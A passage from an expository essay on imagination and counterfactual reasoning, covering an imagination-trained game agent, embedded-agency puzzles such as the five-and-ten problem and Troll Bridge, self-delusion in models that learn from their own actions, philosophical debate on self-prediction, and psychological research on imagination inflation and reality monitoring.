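Imagination helped most at five moves, when the control could no longer keep track of the board but the imagined pictures were still fairly reliable. To check that the content of the pictures mattered, the researchers replaced them with blank images at five moves, and success in Sokoban fell from 40 to 1 per cent. The drop overstates the value of imagining, because the network had learned to depend on having pictures. In a more informative test, they replaced the imagined pictures with pictures of what would really have happened, and success rose from 37 to 81 per cent in Pacman but only from 40 to 43 per cent in Sokoban. Model error was therefore the main obstacle in Pacman, while most of the remaining failures in Sokoban had some other cause.

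On two-box puzzles with delayed traps, where a mistake becomes apparent only later, comparing whole plans raised success from 22 to 60 per cent. With four boxes, however, success fell from 27 to 24 per cent. Checking single alternatives raised success from 22 to 32 per cent on four-box puzzles where one wrong move was decisive.

Training most likely explains why Agima benefited when most of Qian and colleagues' agents did not. Agima had practised producing imagined outcomes and acting on them, whereas the other agents had only instructions and demonstrations in a prompt. A more accurate simulator cannot be the reason, because the other agents had an exact copy of the environment for these tasks, while Agima's pictures were often wrong.

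The comparison is imperfect, however, because Qian and colleagues' agents saw the result of every real action and so had less need to look ahead. The control for Agima was also weak. Another network, trained on the same tasks to produce only actions, solved 85 per cent of the mazes at three moves, compared with Agima's 59 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special training for these games, solved 36 per cent of mazes without further observations, compared with Agima's 3 per cent.

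A second stage of training supports the explanation more directly. The researchers trained Agima on three-box puzzles and rewarded it only for solving them, without showing it how to organise its simulations. It then solved substantially more new puzzles, while the control improved on the practice puzzles but still solved almost none of the new ones. Agima also became more selective about when to imagine a second plan. Before this stage, the first plan had failed in simulation in only 32 per cent of the cases where Agima imagined a second. Afterwards, it had failed in all of them. Agima also concentrated its checks on positions where a wrong move would make the puzzle unsolvable. Qian and colleagues' agents could not judge when another simulation was worthwhile. But Agima bases that judgement on the pictures it generates, so if they wrongly show its first plan succeeding, it stops looking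 for a better one.

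## Supposing one's own action

A chess program models the board and the pieces but not itself, so it can simulate any legal move without predicting whether it would play that move. A household robot, by contrast, is part of the kitchen it models, and its next decision is one of the events there. If the model is good enough and includes the robot's own program, it may predict that decision before the robot has made it. The robot then has to simulate what would happen if it took an action that its model already predicts it will not take.

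Classical logic gives useless answers to such a question because it counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. Once the robot has proved that it won't open the fridge, it can prove both that the milk will be cold if it opens the fridge and that the house will explode if it does. Conditioning gives no answer, because the probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A), which is 0/0 when the robot is certain that it won't do A. Looking for the closest possible world doesn't obviously help either. A program's code and inputs determine what it does, so a world in which the same code and inputs lead to a different action is logically impossible, like a world where 91 is prime.

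### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, uses an easy choice to illustrate the trouble. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The agent is a program that has its own source code and the source code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

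The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though the ten is plainly worth more.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. One might expect such a system to accept, for any statement P, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb showed that it can prove this only for statements it can prove anyway. So if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, with □ meaning "it is provable that",

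□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and from these two it can prove P. We assumed that P is true if it is provable, so P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P, which is equivalent to S. The system has therefore proved S, and P follows.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

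1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search will find a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the five.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the ten, so the second half is true as well, like every "if" statement whose first part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can establish this from the two source codes.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

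The agent finds the proof and takes the five. It rejects the ten because it has proved that taking it yields nothing, and it could prove this only because it rejects the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, and they use "spurious counterfactual" for the same failure in agents that don't rely on proofs.

Everything the agent has proved is true in the classical-logic sense of "if". It expects 5 dollars and gets 5 dollars, so its forecasts are perfectly accurate and calibrated. It can play the game a thousand times without a surprise because its mistake concerns only the option it never takes. More thinking doesn't help either.

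People also make odd predictions about actions they know they won't take. Someone about to pick up the ten might think she would have to be blind to take the five. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, this does no harm, because she still ranks the five below the ten. The agent is stuck because its absurd prediction is about the better option.

### Quick fixes that fail

The rule above favours the five slightly, because the agent takes the ten only if it fails to find a proof. An agent could instead search for proofs of what each action yields, shortest first, and take the action with the higher proven yield. In the simple universe it would take the ten, because "if I take the ten, I get 10" has a very short proof. But if the universe is replaced with a much more complicated program that does the same thing, that proof has to work through the complications. The spurious proof bypasses them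 and stays short, so the agent finds it first.

Limited resources alone do not protect real programs from Löb's theorem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain sentences about themselves, and constructs two that avoid this. However, blocking the bad proof does not by itself give the agent a good answer about what would happen if it took the ten.

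A little uncertainty doesn't help much. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the same way when it reasons about that case. It may also be uncertain for the wrong reasons. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and knows that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Because going right has a nonzero probability, the agent can calculate what to expect if it does so, but it expects to be insane, with bad consequences. If this is why it always goes left, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

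Agents that learn can have the same problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent whose probabilities come from a market in which simulated traders bet on statements. One trader can bet heavily that the better action will turn out badly if the agent takes it. The price moves, so the agent avoids the action, and the bet lapses because its condition was not met. The trader has lost nothing and can make the same bet in the next round.

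### Acting against one's own predictions

The agent could make sure it never knows what it will do. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes that action. If its logic is consistent, it can never prove that it won't take the ten, because it would then take the ten and make the proof's conclusion false. The spurious argument depended on the agent rejecting the ten, so it now fails.

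The chicken rule causes a problem when an agent can learn its choice in a harmless way. *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* describes a hypothetical agent that always pictures a number just before selecting it, and never at any other time, so a brain scan reveals its choice. If the agent sees from its scan that it is about to take the ten, the rule makes it take the five instead.

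A learning agent can instead choose between the bills by coin flip in a small share of rounds, say 1 per cent. In a thousand rounds, it will take the ten-dollar bill about five times this way and see that it gets 10 dollars. The agent must not be able to predict which rounds these will be, because it might then treat them as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones.

In epsilon-exploration, an agent takes a random action with a small probability, epsilon. This teaches the agent what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes the action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the agent's source code and wants a guard who would not steal. A random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or might overlook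 a single anomaly. If the agent concluded that stealing is beneficial and made it a policy, it would not get the job.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* is a test case for the chicken rule and its relatives. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through the stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll under the bridge blows it up, and the payoff is −10. In the first version, the dumb reason is that the agent's logic, a standard system of arithmetic, is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff.

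The agent reasons as follows. Suppose I cross, and suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10. I cross only if I have also proved that crossing yields some better amount. I have then proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, so my logic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, I can therefore prove that crossing yields −10.

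The agent wades instead of crossing the bridge. This is excusable, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so an agent that insists on proof cannot show that the bridge is safe. Oddly, though, the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure.

In a second version of the problem, the agent assigns probabilities and follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. An argument like the one above makes the agent certain that crossing yields −10. If it already expected −10, it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and then it would get −10.

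Demski points out that the sizes of the payoffs hardly matter. If the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001, crossing would be a good bet unless the agent was more than 99.99999 per cent sure that it would cross for the dumb reason, yet the agent would still refuse. Probabilities don't help at the bridge, though they do ease a related difficulty that Löb's theorem raises for agents who need to trust their future selves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results on that difficulty.

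Random exploration doesn't solve the problem either if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb one. Demski connects the two repairs through a series of small changes. The agent takes an action when it has proved that it won't, then when it gives the action a probability of zero, then when it gives it a probability below some small number, and finally at random with that small probability. According to *Troll Bridge*, which omits the proof, a market-based learner that explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 per crossing, until it finds the argument against crossing and stops. An ordinary trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning keeps crossing if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe.

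One reader replied that the first agent's argument sounds sane in plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so I had better not. Demski grants that this may fairly defend an agent that demands proof, but not one that can weigh risks. In a chess example from the same discussion, a player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She then reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so she should leave the queen where it is. A spectator who knows nothing else about her might reasonably draw this conclusion, but she shouldn't, because she is using the move as evidence about herself while trying to find out whether it is a good move. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* makes the same point generally, requiring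 that the value of an imagined choice include nothing inferred from having made it.

Demski leaves unresolved a dilemma in which agents without the chicken rule are open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, while agents with the rule are open to Troll Bridge. I think Troll Bridge matters more as evidence that hiding an agent's choice from itself addresses only a symptom of the underlying problem than as a danger. An agent with the chicken rule doesn't know what it will do, but it still draws a conclusion about the bridge from a conclusion about its own mind.

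### Treating oneself as an outsider

An agent could also ignore what its source code implies and think about itself as it would a stranger who might take either bill. Engineers who build controllers already work this way. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, note that such a controller is not part of its own probability model. Its action only selects which set of predictions to use, so the model cannot reveal what the controller is about to do.

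Demski and Garrabrant reply that this works because a designer outside the problem has divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world has to find that division itself, and there may not be a clean one. If two robots run the same code in the same situation, they will make the same choice, so a robot that imagines changing its own action while the other's stays fixed is imagining something that can't happen. Demski and Garrabrant consider the idea that an agent controls its exact copies completely and agents that only resemble it much less, but they don't know how to make this precise.

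### Mistaking one's own choice for evidence

Systems that never prove anything can make a similar mistake. Ortega and colleagues describe a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. An expert who knows where it is always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from recordings that show which box he opened and what he found, but not what he knew.

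The model predicts the expert perfectly. He opens the left box half the time, and whenever he does, the prize is there. Now the model has to play in his place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, as its probabilities recommend, and gets "left". If it reads this choice as it would read the expert's, it calculates

P(prize left | opened left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

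The model now assigns a probability of one to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if the choice had been "right". The correct probability is still one half, because a random choice carries no information about the boxes. If the frog jumps out, the model can't compute where the prize is, because it has given this outcome a probability of zero and the calculation yields 0/0.

The remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions and everything it observes as evidence. As Ortega and colleagues put it, an agent "cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". The factor for how likely the expert was to open that box then drops out of the calculation, and the probability stays at one half. After seeing the frog, the model correctly infers that the prize is on the right.

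A gambling machine with five levers shows how persistent the delusion can be. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 at random and wins nothing. Its probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 20 per cent to about 8. If it treats its own pull as the expert's, the probability rises to 33 per cent. The pull multiplies the odds on lever 3 against any other lever by six and the loss only divides them by three, so each losing pull doubles the odds on the lever pulled.

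Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each method. The model that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong lever in two of them. In one, it pulled lever 3 nineteen times and won five of its twenty pulls. The model that treated its pulls as interventions tried more levers and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of every run. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the arithmetic also predicts it.

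The same reasoning applies to a language model, whose actions are words. Ortega and colleagues imagine one taking orders in a fast-food restaurant. It says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, the customer corrects it, and it soon repeats the claim. People who write such a claim have usually seen the menu, so in recorded text the claim is good evidence of what is on it. The model made the claim without that knowledge. Later training the model on large amounts of its own text will only confirm its mistakes.

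Ortega and colleagues teach a model the difference by letting it choose an action during training and then having the expert reveal what he would have done. They score the model on the probability it gave to the expert's action, and take the model's own action as given. They call this counterfactual teaching, and show that a model trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions.

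This remedy requires several things that an agent may lack. One is knowledge of the causal structure. If the agent's choice determined where the prize went, opening the left box would put the prize on the left, and the agent's "delusion" would be correct. Another is an expert who is available during training. With recordings alone, the model soon does something that the recorded expert did not, and the recording doesn't show how he would have continued. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because that expert may have known something different. More recordings don't solve this, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues called it an open problem. In conversation, either party might have produced any given word, so the model has to learn two versions of each word. Three words with two possible values each make 8 possible histories, but 64 if each word may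 be either the model's own or someone else's.

The problem disappears when the model can see everything the expert acted on, and shrinks when its observations reveal most of it. A model that can see through the lids does no worse by treating its own choice as the expert's. The problem is worst when the expert knew something that left little trace in the record and that the model can't find out for itself.

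### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether an agent should assign probabilities to its own options. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it should not, and Isaac Levi summed up this view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from betting. Suppose a woman prefers a ten-dollar bill to a five, and someone offers her a bet that pays 3 dollars if she takes the ten. She will pay up to 3 dollars for the bet, because she can accept it and then take the ten. On the usual view, the highest price a person will pay for a bet, divided by the prize, measures how probable she thinks the event is, so her probability of taking the ten is 1. But then taking the five is no longer a serious possibility for her, so she has only one option, and a theory of rational choice would always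 recommend the only thing the agent could do.

Levi does not claim that such probabilities are contradictory. He allows that an agent may have them if it doesn't use them to calculate the expected values of its options, but he thinks they are then useless. In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz objects to both the betting argument and the claim of uselessness. Rabinowicz argues that someone might be willing to take the bet and the ten together but still hesitate to take the bet on its own if she doubts that she will follow through. Levi answers that in his example she controls both, so there is nothing to doubt.

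James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), replies that a probability can exist even if it is hard to measure by betting. He agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always a fallacy, but says the way to avoid it is to keep an action's probability out of the calculation of its value. He also gives these probabilities a role in deliberation. As the ten comes to look better to the woman, she grows more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. This is not wishful thinking, because a belief about one's own decision can make itself true.

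Alan Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that if an agent has no probabilities for its own options, it also has none for anything that depends on them. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq. Without a probability for each choice, he could not say how likely she is to worry. His friends could, even though he knows more about his own inclinations than they do.

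Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps in confidence are ordinary. Before lunch, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it, but she has since found new evidence and is still weighing it, so for the moment no number describes her confidence. They admit that this leaves out what is special about deliberation, which they explain by starting from how people answer questions about their own minds. A person asked whether she believes it is raining looks at the weather rather than at herself, and she similarly answers a question about what she will do by considering what to do.

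In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that Joyce's and Levi's sides differ mostly over words. Joyce counts a growing intention as a belief, and Levi doesn't. But Joyce also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do, which is most of what Levi's side wanted. Vavova states the disputed thesis as a claim about using such evidence.

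The shared principle rules out the reasoning of both the chess player who leaves her queen alone and the model that relies on its own choice of box, but it is harder to apply to a program that has its own source code. The agent in the five-and-ten problem reasons about what its code would do if a certain proof existed, without using a probability for its own action, so a ban on self-prediction would have to cover proofs too. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, comes closest to such a ban. He derives the bans of Levi and Spohn from a general principle against circular choices, modelled on the principles that Bertrand Russell and others used against logical paradoxes. Even with such a principle, someone must decide which consequences of the code count as facts about the choice and which count as facts about the world.

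### Whether counterfactuals are only constructions

Perhaps there is no fact about what would happen if the agent took the ten, and minds build counterfactuals because they are useful. On this view, an agent shouldn't expect the house to explode when it opens the fridge, because agents that imagine such things make worse decisions.

The word "worse" makes the account circular. To say that one way of imagining leads to worse decisions, we have to compare what happens to agents who use it with what would happen to them if they used another, and that comparison is itself a counterfactual. Some defenders accept the circularity. They say that all justification either stops somewhere arbitrary or comes back to its starting point, and that a circle is tolerable if experience can still change the beliefs in it.

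The five-and-ten agent shows why this is not enough on its own. When it judges for itself whether agents like it would do better to take the ten, it concludes that they would not, because it has proved that taking the ten yields nothing. Its way of imagining therefore passes its own test, as many other bad ones would. Experience could correct it, but only if it sometimes takes the ten, and the security guard example shows that even then it may learn the wrong lesson.

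A more deflationary reply is that nothing here needs explaining, because a predictive model gives an output for any input, and a counterfactual is just its output for an input that did not occur. An agent that knows too much about itself can use a simpler model that leaves this knowledge out. Working planners do this, and it is probably much of what people do. But the agent still has to choose what to leave out. If it leaves out only which bill it will take, and keeps the code that determines the choice, it can work out which bill it will take.

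Demski and Garrabrant accept that there may be no correct counterfactuals. But they argue that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't remove the puzzle, because people manage to take the ten-dollar bill and nobody has yet written down a general procedure for how they do it.

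## What passes between imagination and belief

Suppose two cylindrical glasses are equally tall and hold water to the same height, but one is wide and the other is thin. If both are tipped at the same rate, the wide glass spills first. People often get this wrong when asked, but they often get it right if they close their eyes, hold out their hands as though gripping the glasses, and turn them until they think the water would spill. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Learning through Simulation*, take the puzzle from experiments that Schwartz and Black published in 1999. The people who get it right this way have acquired a true belief about glasses by imagining, without pouring any water, even though quarantine should stop an agent from believing things merely because it has imagined them.

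### How imagining can teach

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) and later work that we choose how an act of imagining begins but mostly not how it continues. Someone moving a heavy couch can choose to imagine it standing on end in the doorway. Her knowledge of couches and doorways then determines whether the imagined couch sticks, through the same inferences she would make if she learned that the real one was on end. She can learn from the result because she doesn't choose it. If the imagined couch doesn't stick, she comes to believe that the real one will go through if she stands it on end.

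Schoonen (2021) tests this answer with a formal model in *A Note on the Epistemological Value of Pretense Imagination*. The agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. When it supposes something, the worlds where the supposition holds move above all the others, and the order within each group stays the same. Schoonen proves that if the agent adds only what it already expects in the imagined scene, the most plausible worlds never change. The agent therefore already believed any conditional it draws from the scene.

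Schoonen argues that imagination can produce belief in a new conditional only when the imaginer intervenes and adds something the scene did not lead her to expect. His example uses abstract letters, which are replaced here with a cat and a kitchen door. Suppose Anna thinks it most plausible that the door is open and the cat awake, next that the door is closed and the cat asleep, and least plausible that the door is open and the cat asleep. If she supposes only that the door is open, she imagines the cat awake. If she instead supposes that the cat is asleep and then adds that the door is open, she imagines a sleeping cat and an open door. On Schoonen's account, she can then gain the new belief that if the door is open, the cat is asleep.

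Anna should not adopt this belief. The cat is asleep in her scene because she supposed it was. If she keeps both suppositions in the if-clause, she has learned only that if the cat is asleep and the door is open, the cat is asleep. The conditional looks new because she has dropped one of the suppositions. Throughout the model, whatever the agent would conclude from q after supposing p, it would have concluded at the start from p and q together, provided the two are compatible. An agent whose ranking already covers every combination learns nothing by imagining, but no person or machine has such a ranking ready to consult.

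Schoonen's other limit applies to real agents too. Someone may accept that if Amy squared the circle, she would become a famous logician, but this doesn't show that Amy could become one that way, because squaring the circle is impossible. Imagining can extend an agent's knowledge of what is possible only if the agent starts from something it already knows to be possible. Imagining the starting point doesn't show that it is possible, because people can suppose anything they like. The mover who imagines the couch sliding through once she has removed the door frame still has to find out whether the frame can be removed.

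### Answers without reasons

Anyone who knows some geometry can solve the glass problem without imagining anything. As a glass tips, the water's surface stays level and swings about its centre, so on the low side it climbs the wall by half the glass's width times the tangent of the angle. If the glass is at least half full, the water reaches the rim when

tan θ = 2(h − f) / w,

where h is the height of the glass, f the height of the water and w the width. A half-full glass that is as wide as it is tall spills at 45 degrees. One half as wide spills at about 63 degrees.

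Unlike someone who uses the formula, someone who turned her hands doesn't know which facts her answer depends on. She may not even know whether it came from her sense of movement or from a mental picture. Aronowitz and Lombrozo conclude that simulation is not a kind of inference, because a person who infers something must be sensitive, at least implicitly, to what supports it. A person who simulates may not know which features of the process produced the result or what justifies relying on it.

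Aronowitz and Lombrozo also consider whether she might be observing herself. She would notice that her motor system predicts the wide glass will spill first, then infer from the system's reliability that it would. They object that this inference requires her to know what makes the system reliable, which people who run simulations in their heads usually don't know. The objection seems too strong, since a record of how often her simulations had come true would support the inference even if she didn't know how they worked. But someone trying the glass puzzle for the first time has no such record for glasses, yet still learns the answer.

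She can make her model less opaque by running it again. If she imagines the glasses nearly full and then nearly empty, and the wide glass spills first each time, she learns that the order doesn't depend on the water level. Her motor system already encoded a regularity about width and angle, but in a form she could not put into words or use in an argument. The simulation produces a result that other parts of her mind can use, a change Aronowitz and Lombrozo call representational extraction.

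Physicists can be in the same position with a theory they wrote themselves. Aronowitz and Lombrozo describe a case in which an experiment in Munich in 2001 seemed to fit the Bose–Hubbard model, a theory of particles in a lattice, and one in Zurich in 2004 seemed not to. A third group then ran a computer simulation of what such an experiment would show if the model were true, and found that the model predicts the Zurich results. The physicists already had the theory and the data but had not known that the data supported the theory.

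### What imagined data are worth

Information theory makes the limit on this kind of learning exact. Let W be the state of the world, M the agent's model together with everything it is currently observing, and X whatever it imagines by running the model, including any random noise. X depends on the world only through M, so

P(W | M, X) = P(W | M).

An agent that had already drawn every conclusion from M would learn nothing about the world from X. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source.

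An agent that counts imagined outcomes as observations becomes overconfident. Suppose it has seen a bent coin land heads 7 times in 10 and estimates the chance of heads at 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.14. It then imagines 1,000 tosses, of which about 700 come up heads because that is what its model predicts. If it counts these as real tosses, the estimate stays at about 0.7 but the standard error shrinks to about 0.014. The agent now treats its estimate as ten times more precise, although it has not looked at the coin again. Its model is as accurate as before, but the agent trusts it much more than the evidence justifies.

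The inequality assumes unlimited computing power. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding that move can take a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to what a predictor with limited computing power can extract. By this definition, computation can create information, as it does when someone who can't do the geometry imagines the glasses.

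New information about the world has to come from outside, and simulation can help an agent use it. Aronowitz and Lombrozo give the example of a golfer whose imagined shots land farther to the left than her real ones. She finds this bias by comparing imagined swings with real ones, since more imagined swings would repeat it and real swings alone would not expose it. She could not use one kind of practice to correct the other if both served the same function, although researchers on motor imagery often treat imagined practice as equivalent to real practice in certain respects.

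Hallucinated Replay, a machine-learning method that Erik Talvitie introduced in 2014, makes a similar comparison. Suppose an agent predicts that its first action will lead to a junction and its second to a charger, but the first leads to a corridor and the second to a locked door. An ordinary learner corrects its predictions for the places it has actually been. Hallucinated Replay also trains the model to predict the locked door from the imagined junction, which the agent never visited. The model thus learns to recover from its own prediction errors. The method often produces better predictions than similar ones in environments that the model's structure doesn't fit, though not in all of them. Aronowitz and Lombrozo use it to show how useful inaccurate imagined states can be. The correction still depends on the agent having observed the locked door.

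### A task in which imagining did not help

In *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, Yang and Gerstenberg tested whether people learn more if they stop to imagine what they should have done. Participants planned routes across a desert of 8 by 3 tiles. Some tiles were always safe, and each of the others was quicksand 80 per cent of the time. Participants then watched a figure walk their route, which revealed the tiles it stepped on. They had fifteen attempts at each map, with new starting points, goals and roadblocks.

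In the first study, 60 people took part in three groups. One group only planned and watched. After each attempt, the second group also planned a route for an imagined new day, and the third planned a better route for the day they had just seen. Nobody received feedback on these extra routes. All the groups hit fewer unsafe tiles with practice, but those who revised past routes did not do measurably better. Their real routes contained an estimated 4.67 unsafe tiles, compared with 4.82 for those who imagined a new day.

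In the second study, 98 participants finished by marking every tile as safe or unsafe. The estimated effect of imagining better routes was 0.24 more tiles marked correctly, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.01 to 1.48, so a small benefit remains possible. Inattention can't explain the lack of a clear benefit, because the routes people imagined contained fewer unsafe tiles than the ones they had just taken.

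Yang and Gerstenberg suggest several explanations. Imagining may have taken more effort than it was worth, people in the other groups may have been imagining alternatives unprompted, and simulation may do harm while a learner's model is still poor. They also note that planning was easy once people knew which tiles were unsafe. This last point alone explains much of the result. If a tile is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, seeing quicksand there proves that it is unsafe, and seeing sand once lowers the chance that it is unsafe to one in six. Imagining a walk across it changes neither probability. The people with the two glasses already had the relevant knowledge in some form and needed to extract it, whereas these participants lacked knowledge that only stepping on tiles could provide. Imagining might still have helped them remember what they had seen, but the experiments found no sign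 of this.

### Judging where a memory came from

Someone halfway to work who remembers locking her front door may be remembering the act or only the thought that she must do it. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in *Reality Monitoring* (1981) that memories have no reliable label for their source, so people judge the source from a memory's other properties. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail, such as the cold of the key, and more information about time and place. Memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them, such as telling oneself not to forget. People also consider whether the remembered event fits what else they know.

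If this is right, the human mind can often work out a missing tag of the kind that Cosmides and Tooby describe, so it does not depend only on stored ones. A program that had lost a tag could do the same only if someone had given it a similar method. But the method fails predictably when imagination resembles perception. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) reports that Johnson expected more false memories from procedures that add imagery, borrow features from real events, or make contrary evidence harder to recall.

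### Imagination inflation

Garry, Manning and colleagues (1996) asked in *Imagination Inflation* whether imagining a childhood event makes people more confident that it happened. In experiments of this kind, people rate events such as breaking a window with their hand on a scale from 1 ("definitely did not happen") to 8 ("definitely did happen"). Later, they imagine some of the events they rated as unlikely, then rate all the events again. In the 1996 experiment, with 38 students, ratings rose for 34 per cent of the unlikely events that the students had imagined and for 25 per cent of those they had not.

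Pezdek and Eddy (2001), in *Imagination inflation*, argued that the effect was regression to the mean. Every rating contains some random error. If researchers select events with very low ratings, some of those ratings will be low by chance, and they will tend to be higher the second time whether or not anyone has imagined the events. In Pezdek and Eddy's study, ratings that started low tended to rise and ratings that started high tended to fall.

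Regression surely accounts for part of the rise, but it should affect imagined and unimagined events equally, so defenders of the effect compare the two. Even in Pezdek and Eddy's data, ratings of unlikely events rose by 1.13 points when people had imagined them and by 0.68 when they had not, though the difference was not statistically significant. Brewin and Andrews found a significant effect in 11 of the 17 datasets that tested it properly. In the nine of these that gave the relevant averages, ratings of unimagined events rose in five and fell in four, so Brewin and Andrews consider regression unlikely to explain much.

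Some of the added confidence could also be justified, because imagining an event might help people recall something that really happened. Mazzoni and Memon tested this by having people imagine a medical procedure that doctors had not used in the country where the participants grew up, the removal of a skin sample from the little finger. Imagining it still raised confidence, but by less than half a point. In Goff and Roediger (1998), people performed some small actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and only imagined others. They later falsely claimed to have performed imagined actions more often than actions they had neither performed nor imagined. The experimenters knew what each person had done, so recovered memories can't explain these errors.

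The effect is usually small. In 13 of the 14 datasets with the relevant averages, the change in ratings was at most one point greater for imagined events than for unimagined ones, and the average stayed in the lower half of the scale. Only a minority of people changed their ratings, and the average shifted towards being less sure that the event had not happened, rather than being convinced that it had. But the average can hide a few large changes. In the 1996 experiment, confidence jumped to 8 for six of 112 imagined events, compared with two of 119 unimagined ones. One later study found much larger increases, from about 2 to 5.5, but its events included giving someone a present for no special reason, which many participants had probably done and forgotten.

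Confidence that something happened is also different from remembering it. Brewin and Andrews describe people who appeared to report memories of film footage of a politician's assassination, although no such footage existed. Closer questioning showed that 80 per cent of their statements expressed a belief that the footage existed rather than a memory of seeing it. People can also have a vivid image of an event without believing it happened. In studies that used false testimony from relatives or doctored photographs, an average of 47 per cent of participants had some experience of remembering the invented event, but Brewin and Andrews estimate that only 15 per cent had a full memory of it. The others who had some experience of remembering it weren't fully confident in the image, so their reality monitoring was still partly working.

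It is less clear which clue misleads people. An imagined event may later seem real because of its sensory detail. But people also become more confident that an event happened after explaining how it could have happened or paraphrasing a description of it. Familiarity may be enough, if people take the ease with which an event comes to mind as a sign that they lived through it. A planner would make the same mistake if it judged a scenario's probability by how easily it could generate the scenario, since each run would make the next one easier.

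### When an image is strong enough to look real

Reality monitoring mostly concerns memories, but people also have to distinguish what they are imagining now from what they are seeing now. The brain uses many of the same visual areas for both. It may keep track of its intention to imagine and discount the signals it has produced itself, much as a program checks a tag. Or it may treat any strong enough signal as real, which usually works because imagined signals are weaker.

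Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming tested these possibilities in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023). Participants looked at visual noise and imagined a pattern of tilted stripes in it. In one trial per participant, the experimenters sometimes faded real stripes into the noise. They then asked whether a real pattern had been there. They used only one such trial because people who know that real stripes sometimes appear start looking for them.

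People who imagined the same stripes that appeared on a screen were more likely to call them real than people who imagined stripes at a different angle. This should not have happened if the brain subtracted what it was imagining from what it saw. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain mixes imagined and seen signals and judges the mixture real if it exceeds a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 10, an imagined pattern that contributes 6 and a faint real one that contributes 5 would not seem real separately, but their total of 11 would. An unusually strong imagined pattern could pass the threshold with nothing on the screen.

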